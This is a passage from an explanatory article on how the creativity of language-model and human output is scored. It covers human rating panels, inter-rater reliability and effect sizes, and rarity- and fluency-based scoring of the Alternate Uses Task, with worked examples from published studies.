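# Measuring the Creativity of AI and Human Work: Human Raters, Computed Metrics and AI Judges

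## What creativity tests measure and how a comparison is set up

Creativity assessment is the part of psychology that scores ideas, stories and designs. Psychologists have given people creativity tests since the mid-twentieth century. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers began giving the same tests to large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The scores come from people, formulas or other AI models, and published comparisons disagree about whether people or machines do better. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define creativity and run the tests, before anyone scores an answer.

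### Two definitions and a dispute about intention

Most psychologists who define creativity use the "standard definition", under which a creative product is both original and effective, meaning fitting, useful or valuable. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set it out in a much-cited 2012 paper. Kant called novelty without worth "original nonsense", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023). The philosopher Margaret Boden requires a creative idea to be surprising as well as new and valuable. She also separates ideas that are new in all of history from ideas that are new to the person who has them. Newton's calculus was creative in the second sense even if Leibniz invented it first.

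The scores for originality and effectiveness still have to be combined into one. In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes a root. With equal weights, an idea that scores 4 for originality and 0 for effectiveness gets 2 as an ordinary average but 0 as a geometric mean.

Both definitions apply to the product, regardless of who made it or how, so a language model's output can qualify. Several philosophers think these definitions are too broad. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, discuss an example from Berys Gaut in which a visitor to a studio knocks over some paints and the spill happens to leave a beautiful and original picture on a canvas. Gaut would not call the visitor creative, because the visitor did not intend the picture. If creativity requires intention,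 and current AI has none, then AI is not creative, however good its output. Runco has also moved in this direction, writing in 2023 that AI output, even when original and effective, lacks the authenticity and intentionality of human creativity, and suggesting the name "artificial creativity" for it.

Pearson and colleagues drop the requirement that creativity be intentional. They treat creativity as an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things, and they see visible intention as one good sign of that ability among others. Part of their case is that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because the phrase also appears in sentences that deny AI is creative and as a label for software that artists use.

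In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) separate claims about performance, which concern the quality of the output, from claims about the psychological process behind it. Comparing test scores supports only claims about performance.

### The tasks

The most common test in these comparisons is the Alternate Uses Task, which originated with the psychologist J. P. Guilford. Test-takers list unusual uses for a named everyday object. The test measures divergent thinking, the production of many different answers to an open question. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical use for a brick and a paperweight as a more creative one. The human answers in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) include using a shoe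 as a doorstop or a hamster bed. Researchers can score such lists for fluency (the number of valid ideas), flexibility (the number of different categories), originality and elaboration (the amount of detail). Most studies of AI focus on originality.

In the Divergent Association Task, people or models name ten words that are as different from one another as possible. Rosemary and prickle make a better pair than shoes and soccer. A formula scores the list by semantic distance, which is how far apart the words lie in a numerical map of word meanings. The test needs no human raters, so samples can be very large. Zhuo and colleagues collected 700 answers from each of 35 models and compared them with answers from 26,585 people. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with 500 answers per model. Several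 models in their sample, which runs to June 2025, scored higher than the average person, but the better half of the people scored higher than every model.

GPT-4, a 2023 model, outscored the average person at naming words. But when the same researchers had it write haiku, film synopses and very short stories, a related formula scored its haiku and synopses lower than those by human writers.

Product-idea tasks come closer to the full standard definition, because raters can judge usefulness as well as novelty. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked 140 people and seven models for new features of ten products, such as a backpack and a sofa. Some had to borrow a property from a random source such as a cactus, and others had to start from a user need. Raters found the models' ideas more original and more useful on average, and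 the human ideas more feasible. Across all ideas, the more original ones tended strongly to be rated less feasible. One person, given a pickle as the source, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. It scored 4.78 out of 5 for originality and 1.22 for utility, so it would rank near the top if raters judged only originality.

Drawings are rarer in comparisons with language models. In one part of the long-established Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, people complete and title unfinished drawings. In the more recent Figural Interpretation Quest, people and models say what an ambiguous abstract figure could be. Huang and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4's interpretations ranged more widely than people's, but raters found the human ones more creative.

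### One comparison from start to finish

*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared 81 psychology students with ChatGPT-4o. Each student sat at an empty desk in a quiet room and said aloud as many original uses as possible for a shoe and for a fork, with three minutes per object. A researcher transcribed the recordings. ChatGPT-4o received the same instructions, including the time limit, which the researchers could enforce only for the students.

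The time limit and instructions can together change the result. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave people 30 seconds per object to type their ideas and told them that quality mattered more than quantity. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, repeated that set-up and added a second version, in which people had two minutes and were told that quality and quantity both count. The chatbots had the higher average in both versions, but when each participant's best idea was compared, they led only in the 30-second version. Because the researchers changed the time and the wording together, we can't tell from their data which of the two helped people.

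A single run is weak evidence of a model's creativity. Haase and Hanel (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models and found that the same model, given the same prompt repeatedly, can produce anything from below-average to original answers. Domanti and colleagues opened 81 separate chats on 6 and 7 March 2025, one for each student, so that no chat could build on another. Still, 81 chats with one model are more like one person taking a test 81 times than 81 people each taking it once.

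When no number was set, ChatGPT-4o also gave about 44 ideas per chat, two to three times as many as the students. Other researchers fix the number in advance. Koivisto and Grassini asked AI for between one and six ideas per object, in one to three words each, to match what people typically wrote. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) pairs each of 481 human lists of uses for a brick or a knife with a GPT-5-mini list of the same length.

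Before scoring, researchers clean the answers and hide their source. Domanti and colleagues merged all the answers, removed identifying information and sorted them alphabetically under each object. Two expert coders, who knew neither the aim of the study nor where the answers came from, then rated originality. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite every idea as a short product description, so that raters could not judge by style or length. The drawback is that the human ideas then appear in an AI's wording, but a pilot without the rewriting ranked the models in the same order.

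The last steps are to summarise the ratings and compare them. Domanti and colleagues averaged the ratings twice, once over all of a participant's answers and once over the three most original. They also divided the students into a less original group and a more original one.

| Group | Ideas per participant | Originality, all answers | Originality, best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 43.8 | 1.99 | 2.25 |
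| Less original students | 12.2 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| More original students | 19.1 | 2.11 | 2.59 |

The model scored between the two groups on both summaries. That result is less informative than it looks because the researchers sorted the students by the same originality scores they then compared. The upper group therefore had to score higher than the lower one, and any model near the human average was likely to fall in between. The data show more directly that ChatGPT-4o performed about as well as a typical student and varied much less.

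### Correlation, reliability, validity and effect size

Suppose two people rate four uses for a brick on a scale from 1 to 5. The first gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, the second 2, 1, 5 and 4. Both average 3. For each idea, multiply the first rater's distance from 3 by the second rater's distance from 3, and add up the results:

(−2)(−1) + (−1)(−2) + (1)(2) + (2)(1) = 8

With these two spreads of marks, the total can be at most 10, so the correlation, r, is 8/10 = 0.8. r ranges from −1 (one set of scores rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common. Koivisto and Grassini found r = 0.55 between a semantic-distance formula and their human raters, so the two sets of scores shared about 30% of their variation.

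Correlation does not show whether two scorers give equally high scores. If one scorer gives every answer exactly half a point more than another does, their scores still correlate perfectly. If the extra half point goes only to AI answers, the correlation can stay high while the ranking of people and AI reverses.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. The two brick raters' scores had an r of 0.8. A standard correction for averaging several raters gives their average score an estimated reliability of 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8), or 0.89. Liu and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's raters into two halves, compared the halves and applied the same kind of correction. They got 0.81 for originality but only 0.56 for whether an idea deserved investment. Agreement was much lower among Carolus and colleagues' raters, who reached 0.41 on a related index for single answers. They agreed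 less about the chatbots' answers (0.30) than about the human ones (0.48).

A score is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure, and a perfectly reliable score can still be invalid. Koivisto and Grassini's formula gives the same answer the same score every time, but they noticed that it gave a higher score when an answer contained "DIY". For example, "DIY cat bed" as a use for a box scored higher than "cat bed", which is the same idea. The chatbots wrote "DIY" far more often than people did, so the error would have favoured AI. The researchers deleted the word before scoring.

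A standardised effect size, often written d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Koivisto and Grassini's raters gave the chatbots of spring 2023 an average of 2.91 out of 5 and people 2.47. The gap is 0.44 and the pooled standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 0.46, so d is about 0.95. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot session scored higher than roughly four in five people. On the formula, chatbots averaged 0.95 and people 0.91. That gap is only 0.04, but the spread was also very small, so d is about 0.7.

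By convention, a d of 0.5 counts as a medium effect. In the studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, AI's advantage on divergent thinking ranged from about 0.5 to 2.6, depending on how strictly researchers held the number of answers equal. A small difference can also produce a large d when scores vary little. In Domanti and colleagues' table, the more original students lead ChatGPT-4o by 0.12 of a point over all answers. Few readers would notice that difference between two lists, but it amounts to about two standard deviations because the scores cluster so tightly around 2.

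### What a score stands for

All these scores are proxies. Listing uses for a brick is a useful test only if it indicates something about creative work elsewhere, and psychologists dispute whether it does, even for people. Zhuo and colleagues write that divergent thinking predicts real-world creative achievement, but Huang and colleagues list the gap between laboratory tasks and such achievement among the field's lasting problems, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues call the validity of the Alternate Uses Task contentious. Carolus and colleagues add that different creativity measures correlate only weakly with one another, so the choice of test matters.

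Even if people who do well on the task tend to achieve more, that link does not automatically carry over to models. Among people, one underlying ability might explain both the score and the achievement. A model can reach the same score another way, for instance because its training text included published answers to the same items, a possibility that Carolus and colleagues raise. Such exposure does not prove that the model copied those answers.

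These tests also did not measure the kind of work in which AI solved open mathematical problems in 2026. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) discusses one such result, a disproof of a long-standing conjecture in algebra. The disproof came out of work with the AI model Fable, and mathematicians can check it very quickly without a panel of raters.

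## Human raters: how a panel turns opinions into a score

Researchers score the creativity of work such as a poem or a list of uses for a brick by asking several people to rate it and averaging their marks, because nobody can check creativity the way mathematicians check a proof. The score depends on who the raters are, how many there are and what instructions they receive.

### The consensual assessment technique

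The best-known procedure is the consensual assessment technique, which the social psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. It defines a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes a typical study, in which participants have about 15 minutes to make a collage that "makes them feel silly" from cardboard, glue and coloured paper. About ten judges, often artists, then rate the collages.

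The judges need enough experience in the field to have formed their own sense of what is good, and they should all have roughly the same amount of experience. They do not need to be famous. Children and adults from many backgrounds can rate paper collages reliably, but far fewer people could rate work in physics. The researcher gives the judges no training or criteria, and the judges do not confer.

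Judges rate the products against one another, because nearly all amateur work would get the lowest mark if compared with the greatest works in the field. Each judge sees the products in a different random order. Otherwise, judges might agree only because they all became stricter or more tired at the same point. When the task is new, judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, beauty, so that researchers can check that "creative" does not simply mean "well made" or "I like it".

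Finally, the researcher calculates how well the judges agree. If the reliability is about 0.70 or higher, each product's average rating becomes its creativity score.

Judges rate each work relative to the others they see, so a score has meaning only within that set. If researchers added a hundred polished AI stories to a set of student stories, judges who followed the instructions would give the student stories lower scores. A 3.5 in one study is therefore not the same as a 3.5 in another, and a fair comparison of people and AI requires the same judges to rate both kinds of work together.

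### Trained raters for short answers

For tasks with no obvious experts, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick, Paul Silvia and colleagues published a method in 2008 that relies on trained raters. As *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) describes it, three research assistants mark every answer from 1 ("not at all creative") to 5 ("very creative"). Their guidelines use three qualities that go back to Guilford: a creative answer is uncommon, remote (far from the obvious) and clever. Only cleverness has much to do with whether an idea is any good, so the score leans towards originality.

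Each rater gives a single mark, which makes it hard to know how much weight they gave to each quality (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018, *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*).

In the main study, 226 students had three minutes per object to list ideas for a brick and a knife, then circled their two best ideas for each. The raters saw all the answers in alphabetical order, so they could not tell which came from the same student or which had been circled. They gave 9,672 marks to more than 3,200 answers. Silvia and colleagues also tried a shortcut in which raters gave one mark to a person's whole list. This required only 14% as many marks, but the scores were less informative about the students. Personality questionnaires accounted for 16% of the variation in the shortcut scores, compared with 48% for scores based on the two best answers.

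Researchers train raters because training usually makes them agree more. Hennessey and colleagues caution that once a researcher has taught raters what to reward, their agreement may only show that they learned the guidelines.

### How many raters a panel needs

Researchers often measure a panel's agreement with the intraclass correlation. It divides the variation in a set of marks into a part that comes from differences between the works and a part that comes from the raters (error), and reports the first part as a share of the total:

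ICC = variation between works / (variation between works + error)

The intraclass correlation has a consistency version, which ignores constant differences in strictness between raters, and an absolute agreement version, which counts them as error. If one rater gives four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency version is a perfect 1 and the absolute agreement version is 0.77.

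Averaging several raters shrinks the error, since one rater's slips tend to cancel another's. With n raters, the error in the average is one nth as large. If r is the reliability of a single rater, this leads to the Spearman-Brown formula, the correction that took the two brick raters from 0.8 to 0.89:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Take a single rater with a reliability of 0.3:

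| Raters | Calculation | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1.5 / 2.2 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 4.5 / 5.2 | 0.87 |

Five such raters just miss the usual threshold of 0.70, and a sixth takes the panel to 0.72. The next nine add only 0.15.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate one rater's reliability from the panel's. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, pooled about 50,000 answers from eight German studies that used trained raters. Across the studies, the reliability of three raters' average ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, which implies 0.55 to 0.75 for one rater, well above the 0.3 in the example.

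Adding raters does not fix every weakness in a score. Hass and colleagues had three people with no special training rate answers about a brick and a knife. The reliability of the test-takers' scores was 0.65. By the same calculation, even an unlimited number of raters would have raised it only to about 0.71, because people who did well with one object did not always do well with the other. Three raters scoring answers about four objects would have been enough to reach 0.80.

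The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the works differ in quality. If they are all about equally good, it comes out low however careful the raters are. This could help explain why Carolus and colleagues' raters agreed less about chatbots' answers than about people's.

### Experts and lay raters

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues asked 205 students to write a haiku-like poem about science fiction in ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22, so one group's ratings accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the other's.

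The average of the students' marks had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83, but only because there were so many students. A single student's reliability works out at about 0.12, against about 0.3 for a single poet, and ten students would have reached about 0.58. The ranking from more than a hundred students was stable, but very different from the poets'.

The students also gave higher scores, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. That gap is less certain than the correlation, because the published table lists a highest student average of 6.88, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 6.

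How far lay raters can replace experts depends on the task. For short stories, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) found a much higher correlation between lay and expert ratings, 0.71. The table also includes an early study by Amabile of collages by 22 girls, and ratings collected by Hass and colleagues.

| Work | Groups of raters | Correlation |
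|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction poems | Published poets and students | 0.22 |
| Collages | Artists and psychologists | 0.44 |
| Collages | Artists and art teachers | 0.65 |
| Short stories | Experts and novices | 0.71 |
| Uses for a brick | Trained assistants and crowd workers | 0.80 |
| Uses for a knife | Trained assistants and crowd workers | 0.82 |

Poetry could be a special case, since much of what poets value in a poem depends on having read other poems. In *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (2015), Lamb, Brown and Clarke tested whether specific criteria would help lay raters. They collected 90 short contemporary poems. Thirty came from *Poetry Magazine*, one of the most prestigious venues in the field, and 30 from lesser-known online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The last 30 came from the newcomers' section of a poetry forum, excluding any that a moderator had praised.

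Crowd workers in the United States rated the poems with one of four questionnaires, each based on a published scheme for judging creative computer programs. Every poem got 20 responses per questionnaire, on scales from −4 to +4.

| Criterion | Professional | Minor magazines | Amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Author's skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Liking | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
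| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The amateur poems scored higher than the professional ones on six of the nine criteria. The professional poems led only on novelty, and the differences between the groups on the other two criteria were not statistically significant. Carelessness does not explain the result, because careless workers would have rated all the groups alike, and adding test questions and bonuses did not change the pattern. Lamb and colleagues think the professional poems were too hard to read. Raters may have scored those poems higher on novelty mainly because they did not understand them.

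To test that explanation, they repeated the study with children's poems, ten by established writers such as Shel Silverstein and ten by amateurs on a website. The preference for amateur work disappeared, which fits the idea that difficulty had put readers off. Raters gave the established writers somewhat higher marks on most criteria, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so lay raters could not reliably tell skilled from unskilled poems even when the poems were easy.

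The design assumes that a magazine's editors pick the more creative poems. Lamb and colleagues accept that this is debatable, since editors have their own tastes and biases. But even if the crowd's judgment is more trustworthy, the two groups would still pick different winners. The result of any comparison between AI and human poems therefore depends on who judges them, and a model that writes clear, conventional verse has an advantage with a lay panel.

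Examples may help lay raters more than lists of criteria do. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran showed non-experts 16 drawings along with the marks experts had given them. The non-experts' ratings of a new set of drawings then correlated with the experts' at 0.91. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) suggest a possible compromise, which is to use people with some experience but no recognised standing, such as creative writing students.

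### Strictness, scale use, instructions and fatigue

Some raters are harsher than others. Hass and colleagues found that differences in strictness accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings of alternate uses, slightly more than real differences between the test-takers (24%). For a task about imaginary scenarios, such as people no longer needing sleep, strictness accounted for 57%. The raters still ranked the test-takers in much the same order, so strictness does little harm if every rater marks every answer. But if a strict rater gets most of the AI answers and a generous one gets most of the human answers, the difference in strictness can decide the result.

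Raters also avoid the top of the scale. Silvia and colleagues' raters rarely chose 4 or 5 when they gave whole lists a single mark, and marks in the German studies bunched in the low to middle range. The average on a five-point scale is therefore below the midpoint, and the scores of about 2 that ChatGPT-4o and the students received in Domanti and colleagues' experiment are normal for this kind of rating.

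Kaufman and colleagues tried to keep scores from bunching by telling their judges to use the full scale and to put roughly the same number of poems at each of the six levels. A judge who put exactly the same number at each level would have averaged 3.5, but neither the poets nor the students who judged the poems averaged that. An instruction like this spreads the scores out, but it also forces judges to separate works they may think are equally good.

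The wording of the scale can matter even more. Hass and colleagues replaced a scale running from "not at all creative" to "very creative" with one running from "very obvious" to "very imaginative". The average rating for uses for a brick rose from 1.69 to 2.32, although the answers were the same ones Silvia's team had rated. For the question about sleep, the new ratings had almost no relation to the old ones (r = −0.10). The raters also differed, so the data do not show how much of the change came from the wording.

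The poetry study has a similar puzzle. Two of its four questionnaires included the same pair of questions about a poem's quality, but amateur poems scored 1.40 on that pair in one questionnaire and 0.72 in the other. The second questionnaire also included a question about whether the poem was clichéd, which may have made people harsher, though the two groups of workers could also have differed by chance.

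Tiredness is harder to measure. Saretzki and colleagues cite research in which a heavier workload led to more disagreement between raters, and a single study can require thousands of marks. Alphabetical order hides who wrote what, but unlike Amabile's random order, it doesn't protect against raters tiring at the same point. If they all work through the same list from A to Z, this may happen, and the effect of fatigue on their scores would then look like agreement.

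Raters also differ in what they know. In the German studies, one rater might mark "guiro" as incomprehensible while others recognise it as a musical instrument. Raters' beliefs about who made the work can also change their marks, and a later section covers the belief that an AI made it.

### Professionals who disagree

Researchers usually try to reduce disagreement between raters, but Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that some disagreement about creative work is worth keeping. Their study drew on Contra, a network of independent creative professionals where most of the researchers work. Twenty-eight professionals from 13 countries judged advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps, all made by AI models. The benchmark can therefore compare models with one another but not with people.

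For each prompt, the professionals saw the work of four models, two pieces at a time, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. They then rated each piece from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked, and explained their choices in writing. They did not know which model had made which piece, and the pieces appeared in random positions on the screen. The choices, ratings and comments add up to about 15,000 judgments.

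The professionals agreed more about whether a piece followed the prompt than about whether it looked good. One called an advertising image by the model Flux-2-Pro "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Its scores for looks ranged from 1 to 4.

Agreement also changed as the work moved from first ideas to mock-ups to final refinements. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which is 0 when raters' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 to 0.44 to 0.55. Raters' comments shifted to things people can check, and mentions of typography rose from 3% to about 34%. For landing pages, W fell from 0.48 to 0.29, then rose only to 0.33. By the last stage, all four models were producing acceptable pages, and the professionals increasingly chose by personal preference.

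Hopkins and colleagues conclude that AI developers should build models that always meet the standards professionals agree on, such as legible text, and follow the user's taste where professionals disagree. An average score doesn't show whether raters agreed. A piece with four marks of 3 and a piece with two marks of 1 and two of 5 both average 3, but only the second has raters who love it.

The argument is convincing for images like the one by Flux-2-Pro, where people gave opposite reasons for their marks, but less convincing as an explanation of all the disagreement in the data. Hopkins and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure, on which 0 is the level expected by chance, for each model at each stage. Of the 60 values, twelve are below zero and only one is above 0.6. Differences in taste would produce low values, but so would careless marking or a set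 of pieces that were about equally good. With about five professionals per type of work, chance also plays a large part. Asking the same people to rate the same pieces again a few weeks later would help distinguish taste from carelessness, because real preferences should mostly stay the same, unlike careless marks.

### Whether a panel is the ground truth

Researchers who test automatic scoring usually treat the human average as the right answer. Saretzki and colleagues, for example, judged AI scorers by how closely their scores matched human ratings. Psychologists often call the consensual assessment technique a "gold standard", and Cseh and Jeffries examine that status critically in *A scattered CAT*.

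Amabile defines something as creative when suitable judges independently agree that it is. Under this definition, a panel that agrees cannot be wrong, so its judgment can be treated as the truth. Hennessey and colleagues accept this and write that reliability and validity are by definition equivalent in their method. *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) explains that the judges do not even have to know why they agree.

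Kaufman and colleagues, who use the technique themselves, disagree. Judges who agree could still share a poor standard, a misreading of the instructions or a bias. When students and poets rated the science-fiction poems, each group produced a reliable average, but the two averages were barely related. Under Amabile's definition, the poets' average is the better measure only if poets are the appropriate judges. The amount of agreement cannot settle who is appropriate, since the students' average was the more reliable one.

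Defenders of panels can reply that creativity is partly a social judgment. Hennessey and colleagues draw on psychologists who think creativity arises from the interaction between a person, a tradition and the experts who decide what the tradition accepts. On this view, all judgments of creativity depend on their time and place, and later generations may overturn them. Kaufman and colleagues compare the Academy Awards, where professionals vote, with awards that the public decides. A studio that wants to predict ticket sales might do better to ask the public. Likewise, the crowd's preference for amateur poems is a correct measure of what most readers enjoy, and is wrong only as a judgment of poetry as poets see it.

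That reply works well for taste, but originality and usefulness are partly matters of fact. Whether an idea is new depends on whether someone has had it before, and raters may give high marks to an idea that is common online but new to them. This matters more for language models, which have trained on far more text than any rater has read. Raters may also like a gadget that would not work. Adding more raters does not help if none of them knows the relevant facts.

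Researchers can check ratings against something outside the panel. In Silvia and colleagues' data, students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait, tended to get higher creativity ratings. So did students majoring in creative subjects such as fine arts and music performance, by about 1.7 standard deviations, although they made up only 9% of the sample. These links are better evidence than rater agreement alone that the ratings reflect something about the person. Researchers cannot use the college-major check on a language model.

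## Counting ideas: fluency, rarity, and the choice between average and best

People who take the Alternate Uses Task list uses for an object such as a brick, and some lists are much longer than others. A panel can rate each use, but researchers still need a rule for turning a person's answers into one score. Some rules rely mostly on counting, which makes them look more objective than a panel. The choice of rule can decide whether people or AI score higher.

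### Fluency, flexibility and elaboration

Scoring fluency requires deciding which ideas are valid. Patel, MacPherson and Hoffman (2025), in *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, asked 120 people to say aloud creative uses for a hanger and a bucket, with two minutes per object. The researchers excluded ordinary uses, repetitions, vague or nonsensical answers, and answers about selling, borrowing or giving away the object, which would fit almost anything.

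The flexibility score, which counts categories of ideas, depends on how finely the researcher draws the categories. Using a brick as a doorstop, a bookend and a paperweight counts as three ideas but arguably only one category, holding things in place.

Researchers often measure elaboration, the amount of detail, by counting words. "Planter" scores 1 and "a planter for herbs on a kitchen windowsill" scores 8, although the idea is much the same. Patel and colleagues counted words partly because human raters tend to find longer answers more creative. Length can also distort automatic scores, which matters when a chatbot takes the test.

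### Rarity depends on who else is in the sample

Originality can also be scored by rarity, without asking anyone whether an idea is good. In the best-known rule, from 1965, Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan gave an answer 1 point if nobody else in the sample had given it and 0 otherwise. Patel and colleagues instead gave an answer 2 points if about 1% of the sample gave it, 1 point if less than 5% did, and 0 otherwise. With 120 people, that meant 2 points for an answer from one person and 1 point for an answer from two to five people.

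Researchers have to judge which answers count as the same. Patel and colleagues treated a bucket used as a shopping bag and a bucket used as a book bag as one idea, carrying things. In their *Rejoinder* (2008), Silvia, Winterstein and Willse remark that raters "sneak through the back door" of supposedly objective studies in this way, and that often only one person makes the decisions. Under Wallach and Kogan's rule, an incomprehensible answer also earns credit unless someone throws it out, since nobody else is likely to have given it.

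The points also depend on who else took the test. Suppose 20 people list uses for a brick, and one of them suggests grinding it up to make paint, so the idea appears in 5% of the lists. The researchers then test 200 more people, four of whom have the same idea, and its share falls to about 2%. Finally, they add lists from 280 chats with one AI model, 70 of which suggest paint, and the share rises to 15%. One person in ten suggests smashing a window, but the model never does, so adding its lists lowers that idea's share from 10% to about 4%.

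| Answer | Sample | Lists with this answer | Points if only unique answers count | Points with 1% and 5% cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 20 people | 1 (5%) | 1 | 0 |
| Paint | 220 people | 5 (2.3%) | 0 | 1 |
| Paint | 220 people and 280 chats | 75 (15%) | 0 | 0 |
| Smashing a window | 20 people | 2 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Smashing a window | 220 people | 22 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Smashing a window | 220 people and 280 chats | 22 (4.4%) | 0 | 1 |

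Under Wallach and Kogan's rule, the paint idea no longer earns a point when the sample grows. Silvia and colleagues object that this makes a large group look less creative than a small one. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, a review of the methods, favors fixed cut-offs because the threshold doesn't change with the sample size. But fixed cut-offs still fail in very small samples. Among 20 people, an answer given by only one person has a frequency of 5%, so no answer can fall below a 5% cut-off.

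Adding the chats distorts the scores more. The person who thought of paint loses a point because a model often gives the same answer, and smashing a window, a common answer among people, now counts as rare. If the researchers instead measured rarity among only the 220 people, the model would earn a point every time it suggested paint, which it does in a quarter of its chats. The Torrance Tests avoid the dependence on sample size by giving credit for any answer not on a list of common ones. But if the list comes from people's answers, a model can still repeatedly earn credit for its own most common answers.

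### Why a sum mostly measures fluency

The traditional way to score a list is to add up the points. The total is always equal to

number of answers × average points per answer

If people differ more in how many answers they give than in how good their average answer is, the total mostly reflects the number of answers. In practice it does. Uniqueness and fluency correlated at 0.89 in Wallach and Kogan's data, and the typical correlation between originality and fluency was 0.88 in the 2008 norms for the Torrance Tests, so the two scores share more than three quarters of their variation. In 1987, Mark Runco and colleagues called the summed score "weighted fluency". Cut-offs of 5% or 10% do not solve the problem, because each extra answer is another chance to fall under the cut-off.

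Ellis Paul Torrance, who developed the Torrance Tests, and others have replied that creative people have a lot of ideas. Some evidence supports them. People's later answers are usually more creative than their first few, and Patel and colleagues cite a study in which highly creative people gave more uncommon associations mainly because they gave more associations overall. On this view, a score that removes fluency leaves out part of how people reach original ideas.

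Silvia, Winterstein and Willse call that reply an "admission of psychometric defeat". If originality and fluency rise and fall together so closely, the originality score adds almost nothing to a simple count of ideas. Both sides may be right about people, since having many ideas can help someone reach a good one even though fluency and originality are different things. But the argument for counting ideas depends on how human memory works, so it does not justify counting a chatbot's ideas.

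### What each correction loses

Researchers have several ways to stop long lists from scoring highest just because they are long. In an invented example, a panel rates two people's answers from 1 to 5. Ann gives eight answers, rated in order 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 5. Ben gives three, rated 3, 4 and 3. Each circles the two answers they think are their best. Ben circles his 4 and one of his 3s. Ann overlooks her 5 and circles her 3 and one of her 2s.

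| Rule | Ann | Ben | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 10 | Ann |
| Average | 2.25 | 3.33 | Ben |
| Best answer | 5 | 4 | Ann |
| Two highest-rated answers | 4 | 3.5 | Ann |
| Two answers they circled | 2.5 | 3.5 | Ben |
| First three answers | 1.33 | 3.33 | Ben |

Averaging removes the reward for volume, but it lowers the score of anyone who goes on to add weaker ideas. If Ben added a fourth idea rated 2, his average would drop to 3, even though his first three ideas hadn't changed.

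Taking the best answer avoids that penalty but makes the score depend on fluency again, because a longer list is more likely to contain a very good idea. In Koivisto and Grassini's data, each extra answer was associated with an average rating about 0.09 points lower and a best rating about 0.14 points higher. They first reported that extra answers lowered the best score too, but corrected this in their 2024 *Author Correction* after finding a mistake in their analysis code. The best answer's rating is also the most likely to be too high by luck, especially with a small panel.

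Scores based on the two answers people circle as their best are only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to fluency. However, they mix two abilities, having ideas and recognising good ones. That may be acceptable, since creative work usually requires both, but a fair comparison would then require the chatbot to choose its own best two answers as well.

Comparing equal numbers of answers is simple, but counting only the first three discards later answers, which tend to be better. Koivisto and Grassini acknowledge that they deliberately held the chatbots back by limiting them to a few short ideas.

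Researchers can also adjust for fluency statistically, by estimating what the scores would be if all the lists were the same length. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) did this in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* when they compared 151 people with GPT-4, and found GPT-4's answers more original and more elaborate. The adjustment is reliable only if the human and AI lists overlap in length. If nearly all the AI lists are longer, researchers have to guess how people would have done with lists that long. And if the originality score is a sum that correlates with fluency at 0.9, adjusting for fluency leaves too little variation in originality to analyse.

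### A model's idea count and its repeated runs
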